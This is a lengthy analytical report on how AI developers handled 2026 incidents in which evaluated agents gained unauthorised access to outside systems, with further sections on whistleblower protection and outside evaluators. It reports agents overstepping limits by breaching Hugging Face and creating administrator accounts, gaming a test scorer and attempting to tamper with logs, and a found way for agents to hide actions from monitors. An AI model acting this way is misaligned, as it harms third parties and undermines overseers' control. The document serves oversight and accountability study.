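The second attempt at containment was much more thorough. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported three days later that it had shut down all work with that family of models, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The day before the clean-up began, agents based on a different model had regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier activity, so stopping the agent that caused an incident isn't enough if other agents can use what it left behind.

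The decision to restart evaluations deserves as much care as the decision to stop them. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and its report doesn't name anyone who approved this. The team waiting for test results shouldn't be able to approve a restart. That decision should belong to someone who first asks the testers to try to reach the same harmful result by a different route, and who can keep the evaluations stopped until they have tried. OpenAI does plan to clarify who has the right to approve restoration.

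### Telling the people affected

Delay in telling a victim has two parts:

time until the victim hears = time to notice + time to tell

OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the first intrusion on 11 July. It took eight days to detect suspicious activity and one more to trace it to Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face the same day it found evidence of a connection, and told the public the day after. Faster detection would have shortened the delay far more than faster legal review.

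Hugging Face had already detected the attack on its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies discovered they were probably investigating the same event only on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

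The figure of nine days also depends on when the count starts. Agents had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face in May, 55 days before OpenAI made contact about its agents. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack, but the owners of those credentials would still have wanted to know.

The wait was longer in Australia, where the government learned on 10 September that a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June, 84 days earlier. That total doesn't distinguish between slow detection, which calls for better monitoring, and somebody knowing early and keeping quiet, which is much worse. An account of an incident should therefore give the dates when the access happened, when somebody first suspected it, and when the affected party heard.

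A first warning should list which systems or accounts the agent touched, when it touched them, which passwords to change and whom to call. It needn't explain the cause, whatever deadline the law sets. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but changing a password unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving a stolen one in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, took this approach in late July, when agents in its evaluations targeted real people on GitHub. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* recounts that AISI told GitHub before publishing anything. GitHub suspended an account that an agent had created, and the two organisations worked together to remove what the agents had left and to notify users.

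### Searching for incidents that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of past evaluations. The company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, about three months before Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July.

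Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 3% chance of including any of them:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,000)⁴ ≈ 3%

Anthropic was right to scan everything, but the fourth incident shows that a first search can miss incidents. All four went unnoticed when they happened, so a developer that has never searched its records can't cite a lack of known incidents as evidence of safety.

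Incidents can also be harder to see when a contractor is involved. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* traces Anthropic's first three cases to Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and had accidentally given Claude access to the internet. Irregular had made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, which hacked a real target. One contractor's error can therefore affect several developers, each of which sees only its own part of the problem. A contract for such work should specify who monitors the agents, who can stop them, and how soon the contractor must tell all its clients about a fault it finds while working for one. The developer should still be responsible for telling any victims, since it supplied the model.

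### Investigating and publishing

OpenAI's investigation was partly independent. OpenAI had CrowdStrike, a security company, check its understanding of events. It also let in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to understand how the models had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

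OpenAI emphasised that the agents had looked for the test's answers online. According to Greenblatt's summary, they had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. A developer that relied only on OpenAI's account would hide the answers better, but Greenblatt's suggests that it should also repair the scorer and keep its logs where agents can't change them. OpenAI says the tampering attempts it observed didn't alter the records that its own monitors see.

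The investigation covered a narrow period. The web version of the investigators' report lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt gave them as 7 to 13 July in his summary and noted that OpenAI had chosen the period. Both ranges exclude the signals from May. The investigators were also studying the agents, whereas the most revealing questions about the organisation concern people: why on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June, and who allowed it to resume in July. OpenAI described its own August report as technical and said it was reviewing its response processes separately, which left the company to examine the human decisions by itself.

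METR has since called for deeper investigations of root causes, covering which safeguards were active, whether the agents had deceived people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish basic facts sooner. AISI published a 35-page report within a week of discovering its problem, while OpenAI's full report came 36 days after its first disclosure. OpenAI had far more to reconstruct, but it could have published the dates of the early warnings before the rest was ready.

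Early accounts of an incident will contain mistakes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that both companies amended theirs, and reasonably argues that amending an account is a failure only if it is done silently. Dated corrections show what the organisation knew at each point.

Publishing matters because other organisations can act on the information, as Anthropic did. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The same month, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing worrying behaviour by its models. 24 Chasa's *AI агенти на OpenAI укривали информация и отказвали да бъдат асистенти*, citing Politico, reports that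 any employee can file a report, after which the company may investigate and decides for itself whether to publish.

### Three theories of how organisations have accidents

Sociologists and organisation researchers studied disasters long before AI agents existed, and they disagree about the causes. Their three best-known theories lead to different advice for OpenAI.

Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents, which Maas later applied to AI, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He traced such accidents to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each failure quickly causes the next, leaving no time to intervene. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, careful staff can't prevent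 every serious accident, and extra safeguards may add to the danger because they introduce more parts that can interact.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had far fewer accidents than one might expect. These high-reliability organisations treated small faults as warnings of large ones and distrusted convenient explanations. In an emergency, the person who knew most about the problem made the decision, whatever their rank.

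Diane Vaughan studied the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed seven people. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on its booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they accepted a little more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Hardly anyone had to break a rule, because the organisation's idea of what was normal had changed.

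| | Normal accidents | High reliability | Normalisation of deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investigators should find | Parts that interacted unexpectedly, too fast for anyone to step in | Small warnings that somebody saw and nobody pursued | A series of decisions to accept the same anomaly |
| What should happen after a repair | A similar accident by another route | Fewer serious accidents, if staff notice more and can act | A relapse, once people get used to the anomaly again |
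| Main remedy | Simplify the system, slow it down or give it up | Watch closely and give front-line staff authority | Have outsiders re-examine what insiders accept |

Perrow's theory fits much of the case. A service for distributing software became a channel between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and closing one route to the internet left another open. The final stage was also fast, with the agents going from running commands on a single part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters of its computers in under 13 hours. But tight coupling doesn't explain OpenAI's failure to act before the intrusion, because it had plenty of time. Its internal team saw the first signs 46 days before the intrusion, and its on-call staff found the message board 14 days before.

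High-reliability theory explains those weeks better. People saw the warnings, but the person who could have stopped the evaluation either lacked some of the information or didn't think the situation serious enough. However, any accident looks easier to prevent once we know which warnings mattered, so to judge the June decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The theory is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can always say that an organisation that had an accident wasn't reliable enough.

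The evidence for normalisation is suggestive but limited. OpenAI calls cheating by models a common and long-standing problem, so staff may have grown used to it. They continued or resumed the evaluations in both June and July after finding serious anomalies. But two decisions, possibly made by different people, don't show that what the company accepted changed gradually. Records of earlier alerts, and of what staff said about them, could settle the question. Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits better. She used the term for the way that dividing work between departments keeps people from knowing what their colleagues know, which is roughly what happened to the leaders who never heard about the message board.

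The evidence favours the high-reliability explanation for how the incident went so far, and Perrow's explanation for why it recurred after the repair. The September escape supports the same conclusion. It happened despite the new safeguards, as Perrow would expect, but this time staff acted on the warning.

None of the three theories accounts for agents that might hide their own faults. NASA's engineers could inspect a seal for damage without worrying about deception. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the test's scorer, although the company found little evidence that they tried to deceive people. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel warns that today's safeguards may not work once agents can understand them and plan around them. If so, even staff as attentive as an aircraft carrier's crew might not receive the warnings they need.

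### How an outsider can judge a response

A customer, regulator or journalist can learn a good deal from four facts.

Time to notice should be measured from the first sign anyone recorded, not from the date the company says the incident began. At OpenAI, the alert that led to containment came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, but 54 days after the traffic its staff saw in May. Both figures are correct, and a company will usually prefer the shorter one.

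Time to notify shows how an organisation behaves once it knows about an incident. OpenAI did well on this measure in July. A long delay between suspecting an incident and warning the affected party needs a specific reason, such as a request from the police. An ongoing investigation isn't reason enough, because the affected party could have been protecting itself in the meantime.

An outsider should also ask who chose the investigators and the dates they could examine, whether they could interview the staff who made the decisions, and who could remove text from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is useful, but it covers only what the investigators were there to study.

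The last fact is whether the company changed who has the authority to make a decision. Companies nearly always announce new monitoring and training after an incident, and OpenAI announced a lot of both. But the June alert did reach people, who looked into it and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since let staff who receive the most severe alerts end an experiment, and its 30-minute rule now favours a pause when they are unsure. In August, it was still working out who would decide on isolating systems, notifying outsiders and restarting work. An outsider can check its progress by asking who would respond if the alert of 27 June came in tonight, and whether that person could stop the evaluation without anyone else's approval.

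## Protecting staff who raise concerns

Someone who answers an alert like the one of 27 June may conclude that the company's plans are dangerous, in which case ending one experiment won't help. She then has to persuade more powerful people, some of whom decide her salary and her future at the company.

Staff see risks before boards, auditors or governments do. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026, eight weeks before the public heard about the attack on Hugging Face. Directors and auditors depend largely on what the company shows them, and a government may get less. When the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the company had answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The state quoted a warning by current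 and former employees to show how serious the danger was.

### Choosing whom to tell

Suppose a researcher learns that a planned model will write out less of its reasoning, so the company's monitors will probably miss more misbehaviour. She could tell seven kinds of people about this.

| Channel | When it suits | What protects her | What confidentiality forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The team can fix the problem | Company policy, and in some cases the law | Little, if the manager may see the material |
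| Internal safety body | Her manager has ignored the problem or caused it | The same | Showing members material they aren't cleared to see |
| Anonymous report | She fears for her job | Nobody knows her name, unless the details reveal it | Little, while the report stays inside the company |
| Board | Senior executives are part of the problem | Company policy, and directors willing to defend her | Usually, sending documents through private accounts |
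| Regulator | The company won't act or may be breaking the law | Whistleblower law, within limits | Secrets that the report doesn't need |
| Outside expert | The company lacks the skill or independence to judge | Written permission, if she has it | Everything the permission doesn't cover, often including model designs |
| Press | Other routes have failed and the public is in danger | Very little in the United States | Nearly all internal information |

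An employee with a concern should normally start with the nearest person who can fix the problem in time, skipping anyone who helped to cause it. A hotline that can take a month to reply is too slow if training starts on Monday. Anonymity works badly in small teams, because if only three people have seen a design, their manager can guess who raised the concern.

Going to the board can be risky too. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, he claims that the accusation was a pretext and that his real offence was taking security concerns to the board. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

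### What the protests of 2024 changed

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In May 2024, the company cancelled such terms for all current and former employees.

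The next month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'* lists their four requests to AI companies:

1. Don't impose or enforce non-disparagement agreements.
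2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and others.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Don't retaliate against people who go public after internal reporting has failed.

OpenAI had already largely met the first request. In response to the second, it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. But both were internal, and company leaders helped run the committee.

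In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who went to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected reports to any government agency. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley had asked to see the agreements, but OpenAI had not provided them by early August.

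Outsiders can't easily check whether a company retaliates against staff who raise concerns. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. The timing is suspicious, but if an employee objects often, she will have objected recently whenever the company dismisses her.

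### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. All three had publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development.

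The dispute began with a leak, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, to disappear. OpenAI suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information, which he denies. About a week later, on 1 October, it dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

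A week after that, Korbak and colleagues published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They denied leaking the story, which they said had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that people can't monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for staff who work with outside safety organisations.

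Each of them reports a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt |
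| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak adds that he received nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. In its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and promises to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* also quotes the company as finding a "pattern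 of misconduct". OpenAI has not said publicly what the misconduct was.

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Korbak and Balesni don't deny using Signal. OpenAI says that it hadn't approved the app but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also says that Wang's access to the executive's email was not itself the problem. OpenAI endorsed the letter's recommendations, though thezvi points out that it would have done so whether or not it meant it.

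They disagree about whether anyone shared secrets and whether safety advocacy influenced the decision. The disappearing messages don't settle either question, since they might have cleared the researchers or proved the case against them. Korbak calls using them basic good security, but an investigator could reasonably see them as a way to hide a leak. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish for legal reasons, but outsiders have no reason to assume it does. An independent investigator could learn a lot by checking how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or kept access they no longer needed. If it dismissed only its critics, its explanation would be hard to believe.

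No court, regulator or outside investigator appears to have published a finding on the dismissals. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so one of the researchers' fears has not come true. But if former colleagues are afraid to speak up or talk to outsiders, as Korbak says, the dismissals have done some damage whatever the reason for them.

### Writing the rules before a dispute

Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. In those conditions, an honest employee can break a rule that nobody has explained, and a dishonest employer can invent one afterwards. Written rules would protect both sides, because the employee could show that she had followed them and the company could identify the one she had broken. They should settle at least:

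- what staff may tell each outside organisation;
- which apps they may use, and how long they must keep messages;
- who can approve an exception, and how quickly;
- what happens to someone who promptly reports her own mistake;
- who, outside her chain of command, reviews the evidence before a dismissal.

Anthropic has written part of such a policy. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of models), which the company thinks likely to leak. This is much clearer than a general duty of discretion. But the OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry might be able to tell METR that a new model would be harder to monitor, but not explain why. The policy therefore needs a secure way to discuss the excluded subjects, perhaps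 with one cleared evaluator or a director.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, restricts conversations with staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's advance approval, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wants to report her own manager could hardly use that route. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Requiring confirmation is a sensible protection against rumours, and the evaluators could keep it while still hearing employees in private.

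### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive leave different gaps. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of them in the United States, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

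| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, and specific, substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk | Contractors, most other staff and smaller dangers |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and suppliers' workers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Most dangerous conduct that EU law allows |
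| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law and failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Everyone, until Congress passes it |

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter that whistleblower laws covered only illegal activity. An employee can report a danger even if the company is breaking no law, but the danger must involve a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

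SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists. Korbak and Balesni may have been protected when they raised concerns with their managers, if the danger was serious enough, but probably not when they talked to METR or Greenblatt. To win a retaliation case, they would have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

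The exclusion of contractors matters because developers hire other companies to test their models. Irregular's staff, for example, could have noticed that their test environment gave Claude access to the internet, but SB 53's protections for employees of frontier developers would probably not have covered them. The EU directive gives contractors more protection. It can also protect people who go to the press if official channels fail or the public faces an imminent danger. However, it wouldn't normally protect an engineer who thought that a lawful training run was reckless.

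### What a developer could copy from Toyota

Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In practice, pulling the cord usually brings a team leader first, and the line stops if the two can't fix the fault in time.

A developer could copy the ban on punishing staff who raise concerns fairly easily, but it would protect them only if it covered bonuses and promotion as well as dismissal. The developer could also let any employee pause an agent for an hour when it seems to exceed its limits, and reserve longer stops for people with formal stop authority. If such pauses were common, no employee would stand out for ordering one.

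People at Toyota usually agree on what a badly fitted door looks like, but researchers can disagree for months about whether a model is deceptive, and a long pause in a large training run is expensive. The cord also deals with faults in work already under way, so it would not have helped Korbak and Balesni, who objected to designs that OpenAI might adopt later. They needed a protected way to argue with the company's leaders and to consult outsiders.

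### Leaks and false alarms

A company can reasonably object that secrets leak through open channels. Free Press Journal reports that, shortly before the dismissals, police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, so the company's fear of espionage was genuine. Leaks can also make AI less safe. After the article about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

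This is a good reason to restrict who hears technical details, but not to stop people from describing a danger. A regulator can receive a report without publishing it, and a director can read a design inside the company's own systems. Closing those routes may even cause leaks, because employees have more reason to call a journalist if nobody inside the company will listen to them.

Some warnings will be wrong, and protection may encourage more of them, but checking them may take little staff time. If staff raised 50 concerns a year and each took 20 hours to investigate, the total would be 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year. Avoiding a single interruption like OpenAI's 11-day halt in September could easily save more than the checks cost.

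Protecting only people who turn out to be right would silence someone who is 30% sure that a model can escape, even though a 30% chance of that is well worth investigating. SB 53 requires reasonable cause for a belief, not proof. Employees who knowingly make false reports shouldn't get protection, and an employer should still be able to dismiss someone for poor work. Dated records of the poor work from before the report would make the dismissal much easier to defend.

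## Letting outsiders check the organisation

Employees can report only what they have seen and feel safe describing. Outsiders can look for problems that staff have missed or grown used to. But the organisation usually decides whether to let them in, and it can set terms that make the check nearly worthless.

### Four kinds of check

Outsiders can test a model, assess the company's written case that the model is safe, audit the company's controls, or work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Each check could reveal something different about the fault in the earlier example, where a new model sometimes reports running tests that it skipped.

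| Kind of check | What outsiders work from | What they could discover | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, often before release | How often it makes false claims | Whether the company knew, and what it did |
| Assessing a risk report | The company's argument, sometimes with unpublished evidence | That the argument ignores the false claims | Evidence that the company left out |
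| Auditing controls | Procedures, records and monitoring systems | That staff closed alerts about the fault without reading them | A danger that no control was meant to catch |
| Working as an embedded evaluator | Internal systems and conversations, over weeks or months | That an engineer traced the fault to one training run | Anything off limits, and anything they have no time to read |

Embedding describes where evaluators work, so once inside they can do any of the other three jobs.

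OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders examined abilities such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in July 2026 Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other recent OpenAI models for signs of deception and sabotage. Such tests are limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and because the released version may differ from the tested one. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning that reliably judging the risks of the launched GPT-4 would have required the group that became METR to test the final version and to train it further itself.

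A risk report gives outsiders an argument to challenge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had relied too heavily on a small survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company that quoted only METR's agreement would leave out its criticisms, which are more useful. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text, but notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence on which the report relied.

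The closest published example of an audit of controls took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including a way for agents to hide many of their actions. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Testing the models alone would not have revealed these flaws, because they were in the companies' systems.

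Some assessments combine several of these jobs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, not tied to releases, so a developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model for its own use.

### Two agreements, a month apart

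In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. It has three tiers:

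1. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
2. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact information, but they may challenge its redactions in public.
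3. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and work much as employees do. Six METR staff have this access, with company laptops, office space and internal systems like those that Anthropic's own risk teams use.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and to retest the company's monitoring. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs.

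The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, the most detailed of the four.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What may it see? | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Whom may it talk to? | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
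| What may it publish? | Its own findings, without approval | Two reports, with conditions on what staff have told it |
| What may the company redact? | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
| What if they disagree about a redaction? | METR may dispute it publicly | Apollo may explain how it affects the conclusions |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports Anthropic's encouragement to staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

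### What the terms mean in practice

A company that chooses its own evaluators can avoid those it expects to be critical. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have corrected for this by requesting an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR reviewed two parts of the report, but a review requested by the trust would have depended less on management's goodwill.

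METR depends on developers more for access than for money. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for assessing risks, although companies give it free use of their models. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could survive without any one developer's help, but it couldn't assess a developer that stopped inviting it, so it still has a reason to avoid offending developers. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Engineers who help OpenAI improve its training may do valuable safety work, but they shouldn't also judge the result.

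One advantage of the narrow scope of OpenAI's agreements is that Apollo's claims are specific enough to refute, whereas evaluators with wide access and no clear question might spend months gathering impressions. But dangers don't always appear in the model or the weeks that a company picks for study. An evaluator confined to one training run could easily have missed the stray file that an agent left on a shared service in April. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI chose, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

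Staff can tell evaluators where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on its approved list. This helps only if assessors already know whom to ask for. In October, METR had asked AI developers to allow private interviews with staff.

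Neither company has announced that evaluators may delay a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that in most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. An agreement could at least require the developer to answer a serious warning in writing within, say, two weeks, and to send any remaining dispute to the board's safety committee before releasing the model. The directors would then have to consider both arguments and decide.

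Anthropic has come close to keeping its September promise, but only for METR. The exclusion of model architecture is significant because a model's design can affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers it dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also presents the programme as support for the White House Accord, whose third layer calls for outside assessment. The programme may well satisfy the Accord's terms, which are much weaker than Altman's promise.

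### Why companies want limits

Developers fear that evaluators will leak their secrets to rivals, deliberately or by accident. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood had to accept escorts and use devices that never left the building. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes further precautions, such as letting researchers read only the transcripts of models they are cleared to study. An evaluator's security can still fail. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and attackers later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

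Publication can also make AI more dangerous if it teaches other developers how to build it faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave this reason for heavily redacting a METR report in November. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would have given others "a roadmap".

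This argument justifies keeping the details from the public and competitors, but not from every independent reader. A second evaluator with the same clearance could examine the redacted evidence and publish only whether it supports the conclusion. Outsiders would still have to trust somebody, but they would no longer rely on a single team that the company invited.

### What evaluators have found, and what changed

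The report that Anthropic redacted is the most important result so far of giving outsiders deep access to a developer. METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. McCandlish says this work was separate from the new embedded programme, but it shows what such access can produce.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One of Anthropic's technical reports had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's comparable estimate was higher, at 1.9, because METR had access to unreleased models and included them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to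 speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training between July and October.

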